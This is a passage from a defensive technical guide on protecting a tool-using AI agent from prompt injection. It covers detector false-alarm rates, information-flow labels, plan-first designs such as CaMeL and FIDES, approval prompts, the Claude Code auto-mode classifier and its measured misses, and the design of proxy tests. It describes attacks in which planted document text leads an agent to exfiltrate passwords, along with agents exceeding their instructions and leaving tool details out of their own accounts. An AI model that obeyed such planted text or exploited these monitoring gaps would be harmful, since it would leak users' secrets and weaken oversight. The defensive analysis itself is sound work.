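- *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) combines signed tool descriptions, a second model that checks calls, and simple rules.
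- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, examine the model's attention, internal values that indicate which parts of the context influenced a tool call.

| Defence | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *MCP Guardian* | Not reported | Median response time rises from 25.1 to 28.9 ms |
| *MCPShield* | 2.35% to 29.41% of servers, depending on the model | 10 to 100 times the server's normal token use |
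| *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* | 3% to 10% of calls, depending on the model | – |
| MindGuard | 0.9% of calls at a strict threshold | Under a second, but needs access to the model's internals |

These figures don't support a ranking of the defences, because one counts servers, others count calls, and every team used its own test set. But they do show that the same defence can behave very differently with another model. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, GPT-5.3 blocked the most poisoned tools (60%) and also the most harmless calls (10%), while the Llama model blocked 42% and 3% respectively. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report that with all of that defence's protections switched on, false positives rose to 21.6% and task completion fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

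MindGuard has the best figures, detecting 91.2% of attacks at a 0.9% false-positive rate. But it detects poisoned tool descriptions, not hostile documents, and Ana can't run it in a proxy because it needs the model's attention values, which are never sent over the connection. The company that runs the model could use it. According to *ChainWatch*, the published tests of MCPShield, MCP-Guard and MindGuard include no attacks that unfold over several calls.

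### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even a detector with MindGuard's rates would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose Ana has such a detector and one tool result in 10,000 is hostile. For every 10,000 results, it would flag about 90 of the 9,999 harmless ones (0.9%) and have a 91.2% chance of flagging the hostile one. She would get about 99 false alarms for each hostile result it catches.

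If a share π of results is hostile, and the detector flags a share d of the hostile results and a share f of the harmless ones, it raises (1 − π)f / (πd) false alarms per real alarm.

| Hostile results | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

Nobody knows which row applies to Ana's inbox. If the last one does, she would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% to get one false alarm per real alarm. Raising the detection rate alone would hardly help, because a detector that caught every attack would still raise 90 false alarms per hostile result. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, Ana will probably dismiss the real one too.

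If the proxy blocks flagged calls automatically, false blocks can leave tasks unfinished. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false block rate per call and n is the number of calls. The same formula applies to repeated injection attempts. CASCADE's false block rate of 1.51% would stop about 37% of 30-call tasks.

| False block rate per call | Tasks of 8 calls stopped | Tasks of 30 calls stopped |
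|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.9% | 7% | 24% |
| 1.51% | 11% | 37% |
| 11.70% | 63% | 98% |

Real errors aren't independent, since a detector that flags a file once will usually flag it again. Liu reports that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, and that tasks had an average of 3.5 results each. The formula predicts a false alarm in about 70% of tasks. The measured share was 59.8%, which is lower but still too high for the detector to be practical.

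Ana can reduce the damage by having the proxy withhold only the flagged document instead of stopping the task. The agent then summarises the other five documents and reports that the proxy held one back. If the flag was a false alarm, Ana has to open the document herself and spend a minute reading it.

### Why files are a hard case

Many ordinary files contain instructions, such as commands to run in a manual, warnings in code comments not to change a line, or obligations in a contract. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false positives on 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly because of instruction-like language in texts such as technical documentation.

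Scanners raise more false alarms on text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 on the usual test, where 1 is perfect, but it flagged about a third of harmless questions and requests about security topics and AI instructions. Keyword rules flagged 22.9% of a larger set of such texts and caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks. If Ana saves an article about prompt injection in her inbox, a scanner may well withhold it.

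Adding harmless examples to the training data helped, but mostly with texts written in the same style. Subject matter also caused errors. Two simpler classifiers flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though the rate for one of them varied widely between training runs. The same classifier caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary. A threshold that works for Ana's letters could therefore fail on her contracts and source code.

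Formatting can also trigger alarms when a file contains no instructions. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. The flagged excerpts were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and when Liu removed the markup, the share fell to 5.6%. A proxy can also remove markup before scanning, but it should keep the text of HTML comments, because the model reads them and Ana normally doesn't.

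The detectors in Liu's test also accept only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so the proxy has to split a long manual into parts and scan each one, with some overlap so that no sentence is cut in two. Each part can trigger a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 1% per part and errors are independent, a manual in 40 parts has a 33% chance of triggering at least one.

*WAInjectBench* (2025) found that running several detectors together caught more attacks of some types, but also raised more false alarms. The combined false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors wrongly flagged different texts.

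### What scanning is still good for

The detection rates above are all best cases, because attacks adapted to a detector succeed far more often than those it was tested on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this for detectors based on language models. But many attackers won't adapt to Ana's scanner. Someone who sends the same document to thousands of people, with an instruction copied from an old demonstration, may use a phrase that a pattern recognises. In Xing and colleagues' test, patterns caught 38.9% of attacks in about two milliseconds and flagged only about four of 621 harmless texts. Patterns are worth using for so little delay, as long as Ana doesn't relax her path rules because of them.

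Ana can add a classifier that only logs its alarms at first. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* recommends this kind of trial for a model that checks calls, because it shows how many harmless calls the model would have blocked. If there are few false alarms after a few weeks, Ana can let the classifier withhold documents from the inbox. She can leave it in logging mode for `project/`, where code and manuals would set it off too often.

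The log is useful even when the scanner is wrong or too late. If Ana discovers that a password leaked by mail, and the log shows an alarm on `delivery-terms.txt` a few seconds before the mail, she can start with that file and then search for others from the same sender. She should also keep a copy of the inbox documents so that she can scan old files when a new attack becomes known.

The proxy must not write the secrets it finds into this log. For a blocked email, it is enough to record the time, the recipient, the type of secret and the file it came from, if the proxy knows it. A log with the full text of every call would contain Ana's database password, and anyone who could read the log could use it.

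## Following data across calls and asking the user

A rule that checks one call at a time can't stop an attack in which every call is permitted. Suppose Ana writes a profile for answering suppliers. It lets the agent read `inbox` and send mail, because the job needs both. A planted instruction can make the agent read one supplier's quote and mail it to a competitor, and the proxy will allow both calls. The mail is harmful only because of what the agent read earlier, so the proxy has to keep a history of calls to catch it.

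### A rule that remembers earlier calls

Information-flow control is an old computer security method that labels each piece of data to record whether its source is trusted and who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). A proxy can apply a simplified version to a whole session, meaning one conversation between Ana and the agent.

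The session has a label (i, R). Here i is either trusted or untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read everything the agent has read so far. A new session starts as (trusted, everyone), because the model has only Ana's request. When a tool returns data with the label (i′, R′), the proxy updates the session:

- i becomes untrusted if i′ is untrusted.
- R becomes R ∩ R′, the people who are in both sets.

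The session can therefore never become trusted again, and R can only shrink. The proxy checks later calls against two conditions:

- Trusted action: i is still trusted.
- Permitted flow: S ⊆ R, where S is the set of people who would receive the data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy under which a call that changes something must meet the trusted-action condition, but a call that sends data can meet either of the two conditions. If Ana starts a new session and asks the agent to mail a contract to her accountant, no outside text has influenced the agent, so the proxy can treat sending it as her decision.

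Ana assigns the labels by folder or file. She marks `inbox` as untrusted and readable by her and her colleagues, and `.env` as trusted and readable only by her. If she had forgotten the path rule for `.env`, the three-call disclosure would go like this:

| Call | Label of the result | Session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read `inbox/delivery-terms.txt` | Untrusted; Ana and colleagues | Untrusted; Ana and colleagues |
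| Read `project/.env` | Trusted; Ana | Untrusted; Ana |
| Send mail to an outside address | – | Refused, because neither condition holds |

The proxy allows the read of `.env` because reading changes nothing, so Ana still needs the path rule to keep the password from the company that runs the model.

The permitted-flow condition also protects the suppliers' quotes, which no path rule could do. After the agent has read the inbox, it can mail a colleague but not the competing supplier. It also can't send a supplier a harmless reply that mentions that supplier's own price. A planted instruction could still make it mail a false price to a colleague. As Costa and colleagues point out, the condition limits what an injection can do but doesn't prevent it.

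The labels have to outlast the session, because a planted sentence can survive in a summary that the agent reads in a later session. The proxy should record a label for every file the agent writes and keep it when `move_file` renames the file. If a file has changed without a matching call in the log, the proxy should treat it as untrusted.

### What the proxy loses track of

The proxy has to mark the whole session because it can't follow data through the model. It could search later calls for text copied from a document, but it would miss a summary that uses different words. It would also miss a figure the agent calculated, such as "65 euros each" for the chairs, because `quote-118.txt` contains only the total and the number of chairs. A planted instruction could also tell the model to encode the text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that unsafe behaviour can come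 from a text's influence as well as its content, and a search for copied text can't detect that influence.

Even a program inside the agent can't track the flow of data precisely. Costa and colleagues give each model output the combined label of everything in the model's context. They also mention a more permissive method that identifies which messages influenced an output and reruns the model with only those. A proxy can't do that because it doesn't control what the model receives.

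Marking the whole session untrusted is safe but blocks a lot of ordinary work. Ana's inbox summary makes the session untrusted with its first call, `list_directory`, because strangers chose the file names. A strict trusted-action rule would then stop every inbox summary at the final `write_file`, the only call that changes anything. She can exempt new files in `summaries`, since no program acts on them, and the summary then needs no approval. But if she then asks for a bug fix in the same conversation, the proxy will stop every edit to her source code, so she should start a new session for each job.

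Costa and colleagues measured the cost with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Their agent marked its whole context in a similar way, though with finer labels than folders:

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole context marked, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The travel tasks didn't suffer because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves.

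### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

The agent can avoid most of this loss if the model that chooses the calls never sees untrusted text. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
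2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the plan needs information from a text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

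A simplified plan for Ana's inbox might be:

```python
summary = ""
for path in list_directory("/home/ana/work/inbox"):
    text = read_text_file(path)
    summary += ask_reading_model("Summarise this document", text)
write_file("/home/ana/work/summaries/inbox.md", summary)
```

This plan has no step that opens `.env` or sends mail, and nothing in `delivery-terms.txt` can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't create a new branch.

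A planted instruction can still corrupt the summary, such as by making the reading model report a wrong price. It can also change a value that the plan uses. If Ana asks the agent to mail the summary to an address in one of the documents, the attacker can replace that address without changing the plan. The policy check before each call is meant to catch such changes.

A fixed plan doesn't work for a request like "do everything on my to-do list", because the steps depend on a list that the planning model hasn't read. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks are like this, compared with over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

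FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It also hides untrusted results in variables, but it plans one step at a time and lets the planning model open a variable. Opening one makes the context untrusted and restricts later calls. The planning model can instead send the reading model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no can hardly carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer.

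Both designs assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so Ana would still have to pin the descriptions. Both designs also have to be built into the agent. A proxy could imitate part of FIDES by giving the model a placeholder instead of a document's text and restoring the text when the placeholder comes back in a `write_file` call. But to produce a summary, the proxy would have to run its own model to read the document and offer that model as a tool.

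### What the guarantee costs

FIDES let no attacks through in Costa and colleagues' tests when it enforced its rules. Hiding untrusted text without enforcing the rules still allowed 21 attacks to succeed, compared with 152 against an unprotected agent.

The result with rules is a little weaker than it looks. Three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's scoring, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. They had also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Ana can't know in advance where an attack will appear, and if she wrongly marks a file as trusted, the rules won't protect her from it.

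With rules enforced, FIDES completed 59.0% of office tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, more in each case than the agent that marked its whole context. It completed only 41.0% of travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With o1, a reasoning model, the travel figure rose to 68%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL in every agent, five models' task completion rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points. The drop might be larger or smaller for a single agent like Ana's. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt.

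These drawbacks are hard to justify by benchmark results alone. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, attacks without CaMeL in place succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The better argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks outside the benchmark. In a large study that the researchers cite, attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model tested.

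### Successors from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking a rule, and it asks the user only about calls that would break one. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3%.

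PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each call. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, Ana answers one question instead of ten. This is risky if the document contains hidden text, like the white-on-white instructions in the Cowork case, because vouching for it would give those instructions the same standing as her own request. Before asking, the agent should show her the full text the model will receive.

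CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It converts the program into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. A rule for Ana's mail might be:

AG(call_send_mail ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path". If a plan mails the summary to an address taken from an inbox document, the plan fails the check before the agent opens the inbox. The planning model then gets a description of the failing path and can write a better plan. To keep the number of states finite, the check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

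Peters-Gill and colleagues found a security gap when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The database contained a planted instruction, which ended up in the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also mailed the details to an outsider. Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded against it in 949 attempts per model, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was on average 3.2 points lower than with CaMeL in each agent.

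### Linking calls without protocol sessions

A history of calls helps only if the proxy can identify which calls belong together, and since the July 2026 revision of MCP every request has been independent. Proxies have lost less than it may seem, because sessions over HTTP were already optional, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and a session identified a connection rather than a task.

For a local server, the connection can replace the session. Every message from Ana's host arrives through the same pipe, so the proxy can identify where the calls come from. If the host runs several conversations over one pipe, the proxy can't distinguish them, so it has to mark them all as soon as one becomes untrusted. It should store the mark on disk, so that separate proxies for files and mail can share it and a restart during a task won't clear it. Only Ana should be able to reset it.

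Following data across calls is harder with a remote server. Google explains that under the old version of the protocol, the session ID tied a client to the copy of the server that held its data. Now any copy can answer any request, and the Model Context Protocol project lists no longer needing a shared session store as a benefit. A gateway that follows data still needs such a store, because one copy may handle the file read and another the email.

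The gateway also needs a reliable way to look up the right history. The client name in `_meta` isn't suitable because the client supplies it and it can be the same for every user of that host. Ana's login is reliable but too broad, since one untrusted document in the morning would restrict all her agents for the rest of the day. A separate access token for each task would be more precise, if the host can request one. The model must not choose the task's identifier, or a planted instruction could make it pick a new one and start with a clean history.

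### What an approval prompt should show

When a rule stops a call that may be legitimate, the proxy can ask Ana. A host's usual prompt shows the tool and its arguments, which for `write_file` means a path and a long text. The proxy can add the file's real location, what would change, and what the agent has read:

```
The agent wants to overwrite a file.

File:             /home/ana/work/notes.md (real location)
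Change:           removes 612 lines, adds 9
Read beforehand:  6 documents from inbox (untrusted)
Stopped by:       overwrite rule

[Show changes]    [Refuse]    [Allow once]
```

This prompt lets Ana see at a glance that she is about to lose her notes. Kolluri and colleagues also recommend showing labels and the origin of data, because an attacker can't manipulate the labels. They haven't designed or tested such a prompt, so it's unclear how much it would help.

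The prompt can show the user which documents the agent read before the call, but not which one caused it. It should leave out the model's explanation, since a model following a planted instruction may give a convincing reason for the change.

### How carefully people read prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the calls are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth reading.

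Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Even early in a session, only about 17% refused, and after 50 or more prompts about 5% did. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Ana would, so she might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it wants users to switch to its automatic alternative.

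This is a problem for PRUDENTIA and FIDES too. Kolluri and colleagues' claim that no attacks succeed assumes that when the rules send a harmful call to a person for approval, that person will review it and stop it.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Ana should therefore set her rules so that an ordinary inbox summary produces no prompts. She is more likely to read prompts if they appear only once a week.

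### Letting a classifier approve calls

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The classifier, a language model, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. A planted instruction in a document therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't talk it into approving a call. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and the model then reasons about only those:

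| | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed (52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

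Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without these safeguards.

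An independent test had a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of these actions were file edits, which Claude Code allows inside the project folder without asking the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% isn't a typical error rate, but the gap for file edits still matters on Ana's laptop. If she uses Claude Code as her host, the classifier checks a `write_file` call to her filesystem server but not the same change made with the built-in editing tool inside the project folder.

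A classifier of this kind works better in the host than in the proxy. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls, which is roughly what a proxy receives. Of the versions tried, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The proxy can still copy how auto mode handles refusals. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If Ana's proxy has refused three attempts to reach `.env` during an inbox summary, it should end the task and show her which documents the agent has read.

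## Testing a proxy and reporting what it catches

Ana's proxy now has path rules, a text scanner and a record of earlier calls, but she has no evidence that they stop attacks or that she can still work with them in place. A small team can get that evidence by running the same tasks with and without the proxy and comparing what happens to the files.

### Build a disposable copy

The team copies Ana's folder structure to a virtual machine and fills it with invented documents. `project/.env` gets a fake password, `.ssh` a fake key and `work-private` a fake tax return with an invented reference number. Every secret should be a different random string, so that the team can trace a leaked one to its file. A stand-in for the mail server offers the same `send_mail` tool with the same description, but saves each message in a local outbox instead of sending it. The machine can connect only to the company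 that runs the model, and it logs attempts to connect anywhere else.

Before each run, the team restores the machine from a snapshot, because a planted sentence that survived in a summary could affect the next run. After the run, a script compares every file with the snapshot and lists the messages in the outbox.

The harmless tasks should resemble Ana's real work, such as summarizing her inbox, fixing a bug and replying to a supplier. Some should use texts that tend to cause false alarms, like a software manual, a contract and an article about prompt injection. At least one should need a file that the policy doesn't permit, like the parts list in `project`, because real tasks sometimes need such files.

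For the attacks, the team can take instructions from published test collections and adapt the file names. Each attack class needs its own tasks:

| Attack class | Where the planted text is | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by mail | Inbox document | A message in the outbox that the task didn't call for |
| Disclosure through a file | Inbox document | A remote link in `summaries`, or a fake secret in a shared folder |
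| Settings and instruction files | Inbox document | Any change in `.vscode` or `.git`, or a new `AGENTS.md` |
| Altered or lost documents | Inbox document | Any change to a file that the task should leave alone |
| Escape from the allowed directory | Inbox document, plus a symbolic link in `project` | The fake key or tax reference in a tool result |
| Tool poisoning | Tool description on an extra test server | File contents in a call to that server |

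The team should add a few tasks with no attacker, such as the ambiguous request for a summary "into notes.md", and check whether the agent keeps the old notes.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user's request leaves the choice of action to the content the agent reads. A test that contains only precise requests like "summarise these six documents" will therefore underestimate the risk of open-ended ones like "deal with the letters in my inbox".

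Each task runs with and without the proxy, using the same host, model and settings. Alternating the two is better than doing all the runs without the proxy first, because the provider may update the model during the test.

The team should also send harmful calls straight to the proxy with a short script, without a model. The ten calls used to check Ana's policy are a good start. The script takes seconds and gives the same result each time, so the team can run it after every change to the rules. It doesn't test whether an agent would make those calls or find another route after a refusal.

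### Judge by the files and the outbox

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026), a test framework for MCP servers, uses a program to decide each outcome from the recorded calls and the final state. Hao and Tan compared these records with the agent's account in 19 runs of an email task. The accounts diverged from the records in 12 runs, the same 12 in which the agent sent something out.

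This is less serious than it sounds, because in every case the agent admitted sending the message and left out only the name of the tool it had used. It never denied an action or invented one. But someone investigating a leak needs to know which tool sent the data. Also, 19 runs with one small model (GPT-4.1 mini) can't rule out that agents sometimes hide more.

For each task, the team should write down in advance which changes are acceptable. An inbox summary, for example, may create one new file in `summaries` and nothing else, so sending any message is a failure. Checking for unlisted changes is safer than searching the outbox for the fake password, because the model might encode the password or send only half of it.

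To detect reads, the team also needs the host's record of the conversation, because the proxy's log would miss reads made with a built-in tool. If the fake password appears in any tool result in that record, the team should count it as a disclosure, even if the agent did nothing with it.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attack runs that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attack runs |
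| Completed harmless tasks | Harmless runs that end with the correct result ÷ all harmless runs |
| False blocks per call | Harmless calls refused ÷ all harmless calls |
| False blocks per task | Harmless runs with at least one refusal ÷ all harmless runs |
| Referrals | Questions to the user per task, counted separately for harmless and attack runs |
| Added delay | Time per call with the proxy minus time without it |

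The attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because a proxy that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero. Zheng and colleagues report both rates for the gateways they compared. *Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends also measuring how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, and criticises InjecAgent, an older benchmark, for reporting only attack success. If the proxy stops the whole task because of one hostile document, any stranger who has Ana's address can prevent her from getting a summary.

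Counting false blocks per task is closer to what Ana would notice. If a model retries a wrongly refused read four times, a per-call count records five false blocks, but only one task was interrupted.

How testers treat referrals can change the result completely, as the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed for CASCADE. In a test, a script has to answer the questions in Ana's place. The team can run the attacks twice, once with a script that refuses every request and once with one that approves every request. The first run gives the attack success rate with a perfectly careful user, and the second gives the rate with a user who clicks "Allow" without reading. Ana's real protection is somewhere between the two. If the two rates are far apart, most of her protection depends on her attention.

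An average is a poor summary of delay because a few slow calls can matter more than a typical one. Maloyan and Namiot report the median delay and the delays for the slowest 5% and 1% of messages for AttestMCP, their proposed extension that authenticates messages. Once AttestMCP had stored the server's certificate, the median delay was 2.4 milliseconds per message, and the slowest 1% took at least 6.2 milliseconds. For the first message, before the certificate was stored, the median was 8.3 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 21.7. These delays are too short to notice, but a proxy that sends doubtful texts to a language model could have a median of a few milliseconds and still make Ana wait several seconds for some documents.

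### Separate the model's refusals from the proxy's blocks

An attack can fail before it reaches the proxy if the model refuses the planted instruction or ignores it and continues with the user's task. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites research in which most failed attacks failed because the model ignored them. The model may also follow the instruction and make a harmful call, which the proxy then stops. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) objects to combining these outcomes into one success rate because they have very different implications for the design of a defence.

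The error is easiest to see in numbers. The ones below are invented. One proxy, which checks only the arguments of calls, runs with two models against the same 200 attacks:

| Invented results | Strong model, no proxy | Strong model, proxy | Weak model, no proxy | Weak model, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignored or refused the instruction | 196 | 196 | 120 | 120 |
| Proxy stopped the harmful call | – | 1 | – | 60 |
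| Attack succeeded | 4 | 3 | 80 | 20 |
| Attacks that failed for any reason | 98% | 98.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful calls that the proxy stopped | – | 1 of 4 | – | 60 of 80 |

A vendor could truthfully report that 98.5% of attacks failed behind this proxy, even though the proxy stopped only one of them. With the weak model, the proxy prevented 60 attacks, but only 90% of attacks failed.

The test with the strong model had too few attempts to give a useful estimate of the proxy's block rate. The proxy blocked one of four attempts, which is compatible with a true block rate from about 1% to 81%. That range includes the 75% measured with the weak model.

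A proxy that does nothing can look excellent in a real test if the model already resists the attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 with no added defence let through 0.2% of 935 planted instructions from AgentDojo. With various defences, the rate was between 0.0% and 0.7%. When the attackers injected false data instead of instructions, each defence except the strictest version of CaMeL let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of attacks. Ana's team should therefore also test the proxy with documents that mislead the agent without giving it orders.

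Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much credit belongs to a guardrail, in this case a classifier that screens messages before a chat model receives them. It replaces a blocked message's answer with a fixed sentence, so an exact search for that sentence separates its blocks from the model's own refusals. They sent disguised harmful requests to two models behind the same classifier:

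| What the classifier could read | Blocked by the classifier, out of 100 | Its share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28 to 30 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | 99% |

The last row can't happen in practice, because an attacker doesn't send the undisguised request. But some published test programs give that request to the defence anyway, because they store only one version of each prompt. Ana's team would make the same mistake if it tested the scanner on a list of attack sentences instead of on the files and tool results that would contain them. The test should also include a scanned page, which reaches the proxy as image data.

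These experiments were on chat, but the counting method also works for a proxy. Every refusal should be logged with a fixed code so the team can count the codes.

Testing a proxy that scans documents also requires a matching run without the proxy, which is the only way to show whether the attack would have worked. The proxy acts before the model has read the text, so it may withhold a document whose instructions the model would have ignored. In that case, the log records a block even though the proxy prevented no attack, and the user may have lost a useful summary.

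One way to get enough real attempts is to test on attacks that are known to work. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) ran 22,899 attacks against an undefended agent. The model resisted 97.2% of them, and the paper then compared defences using only the 649 that succeeded. Splitting the agent in two, so that the part that read mail had no tool for sending it, stopped all but 2 of the 649.

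This selection has a small bias. Models don't respond the same way every time, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. A team that doesn't do this second undefended run will count those failures as attacks the defence stopped. The bias hardly matters when only 2 of the 649 still succeed, but it could matter for a proxy that halves the success rate.

Ana's team won't have 22,899 attacks, so it can use a weaker model for part of the test to give the proxy more harmful calls to catch. Those results test the proxy's rules but don't measure Ana's risk. They may also overstate how well the proxy works, because a stronger model is better at finding another route after the proxy refuses a call. The team still needs a few runs with the model Ana uses.

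### How many attacks are enough

Suppose no attack succeeds in the test. If the true success rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attacks without a success | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
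| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The same rule applies to false blocks. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) reports a gateway that intercepted all 100 attacks in its test and none of the 50 harmless samples, but warns that this doesn't guarantee complete robustness. By the rule, the gateway could still miss up to 3.0% of attacks and block up to 5.8% of harmless requests. If Ana's proxy got the same result on 50 harmless calls, its false block rate could be as high as 5.8% per call, which would interrupt 38% of her eight-call summaries.

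Independent runs are hard to get. If the team runs five attacks 20 times each, it has 100 runs but only five attacks. If every repeat of an attack gives the same result, the test provides only as much information as five runs, and the true rate could be as high as 45%. With a limited budget, adding different attacks is more informative than repeating the same ones.

Some repeats are useful, though, because an attack that works one time in three is still dangerous. In part of their work, Hao and Tan ran each attack three times and took a majority vote, which would record such an attack as a failure. Ana's team should count each run separately.

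The rule also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A thousand failed mail attacks are not evidence that poisoned tool descriptions would fail too, so each class of attack needs its own count.

### When the checklist improves and the test doesn't

MCP Pitfall Lab includes a document workflow similar to Ana's. The server can read and write files in a folder with confidential documents, and an attack succeeds if sensitive content ends up somewhere the attacker can access. Hao and Tan compared a deliberately insecure server with a hardened one. The hardened server accepts only permitted values for sensitive arguments and logs its calls. Its tool descriptions no longer contain instructions. These changes added 15 lines of code.

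A program that inspects the server's code and tool descriptions found nine problems in the careless version and none in the hardened one. The risk score that Hao and Tan derive from these findings fell from 10 to 0. But when they ran the attacks, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%.

With only 36 runs, all on older OpenAI models, a difference of this size could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that hardening made the server less safe. The result does undermine the score of 0. The inspection can find only what its rules describe, and it missed all four cases in the test servers where data moved from one tool to another or from an image into a call. It also gave the hardened servers a clean report even though their schemas set no limits on the free text they accepted for arguments such as destinations.

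Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs across all workflows and four models. Attacks hidden in images succeeded most often, at 38.7%, compared with 34.5% for malicious servers and 22.6% for poisoned tool descriptions.

Ana should therefore rerun the attack tasks after every change to the rules, even one that is obviously an improvement.

### Coverage on paper

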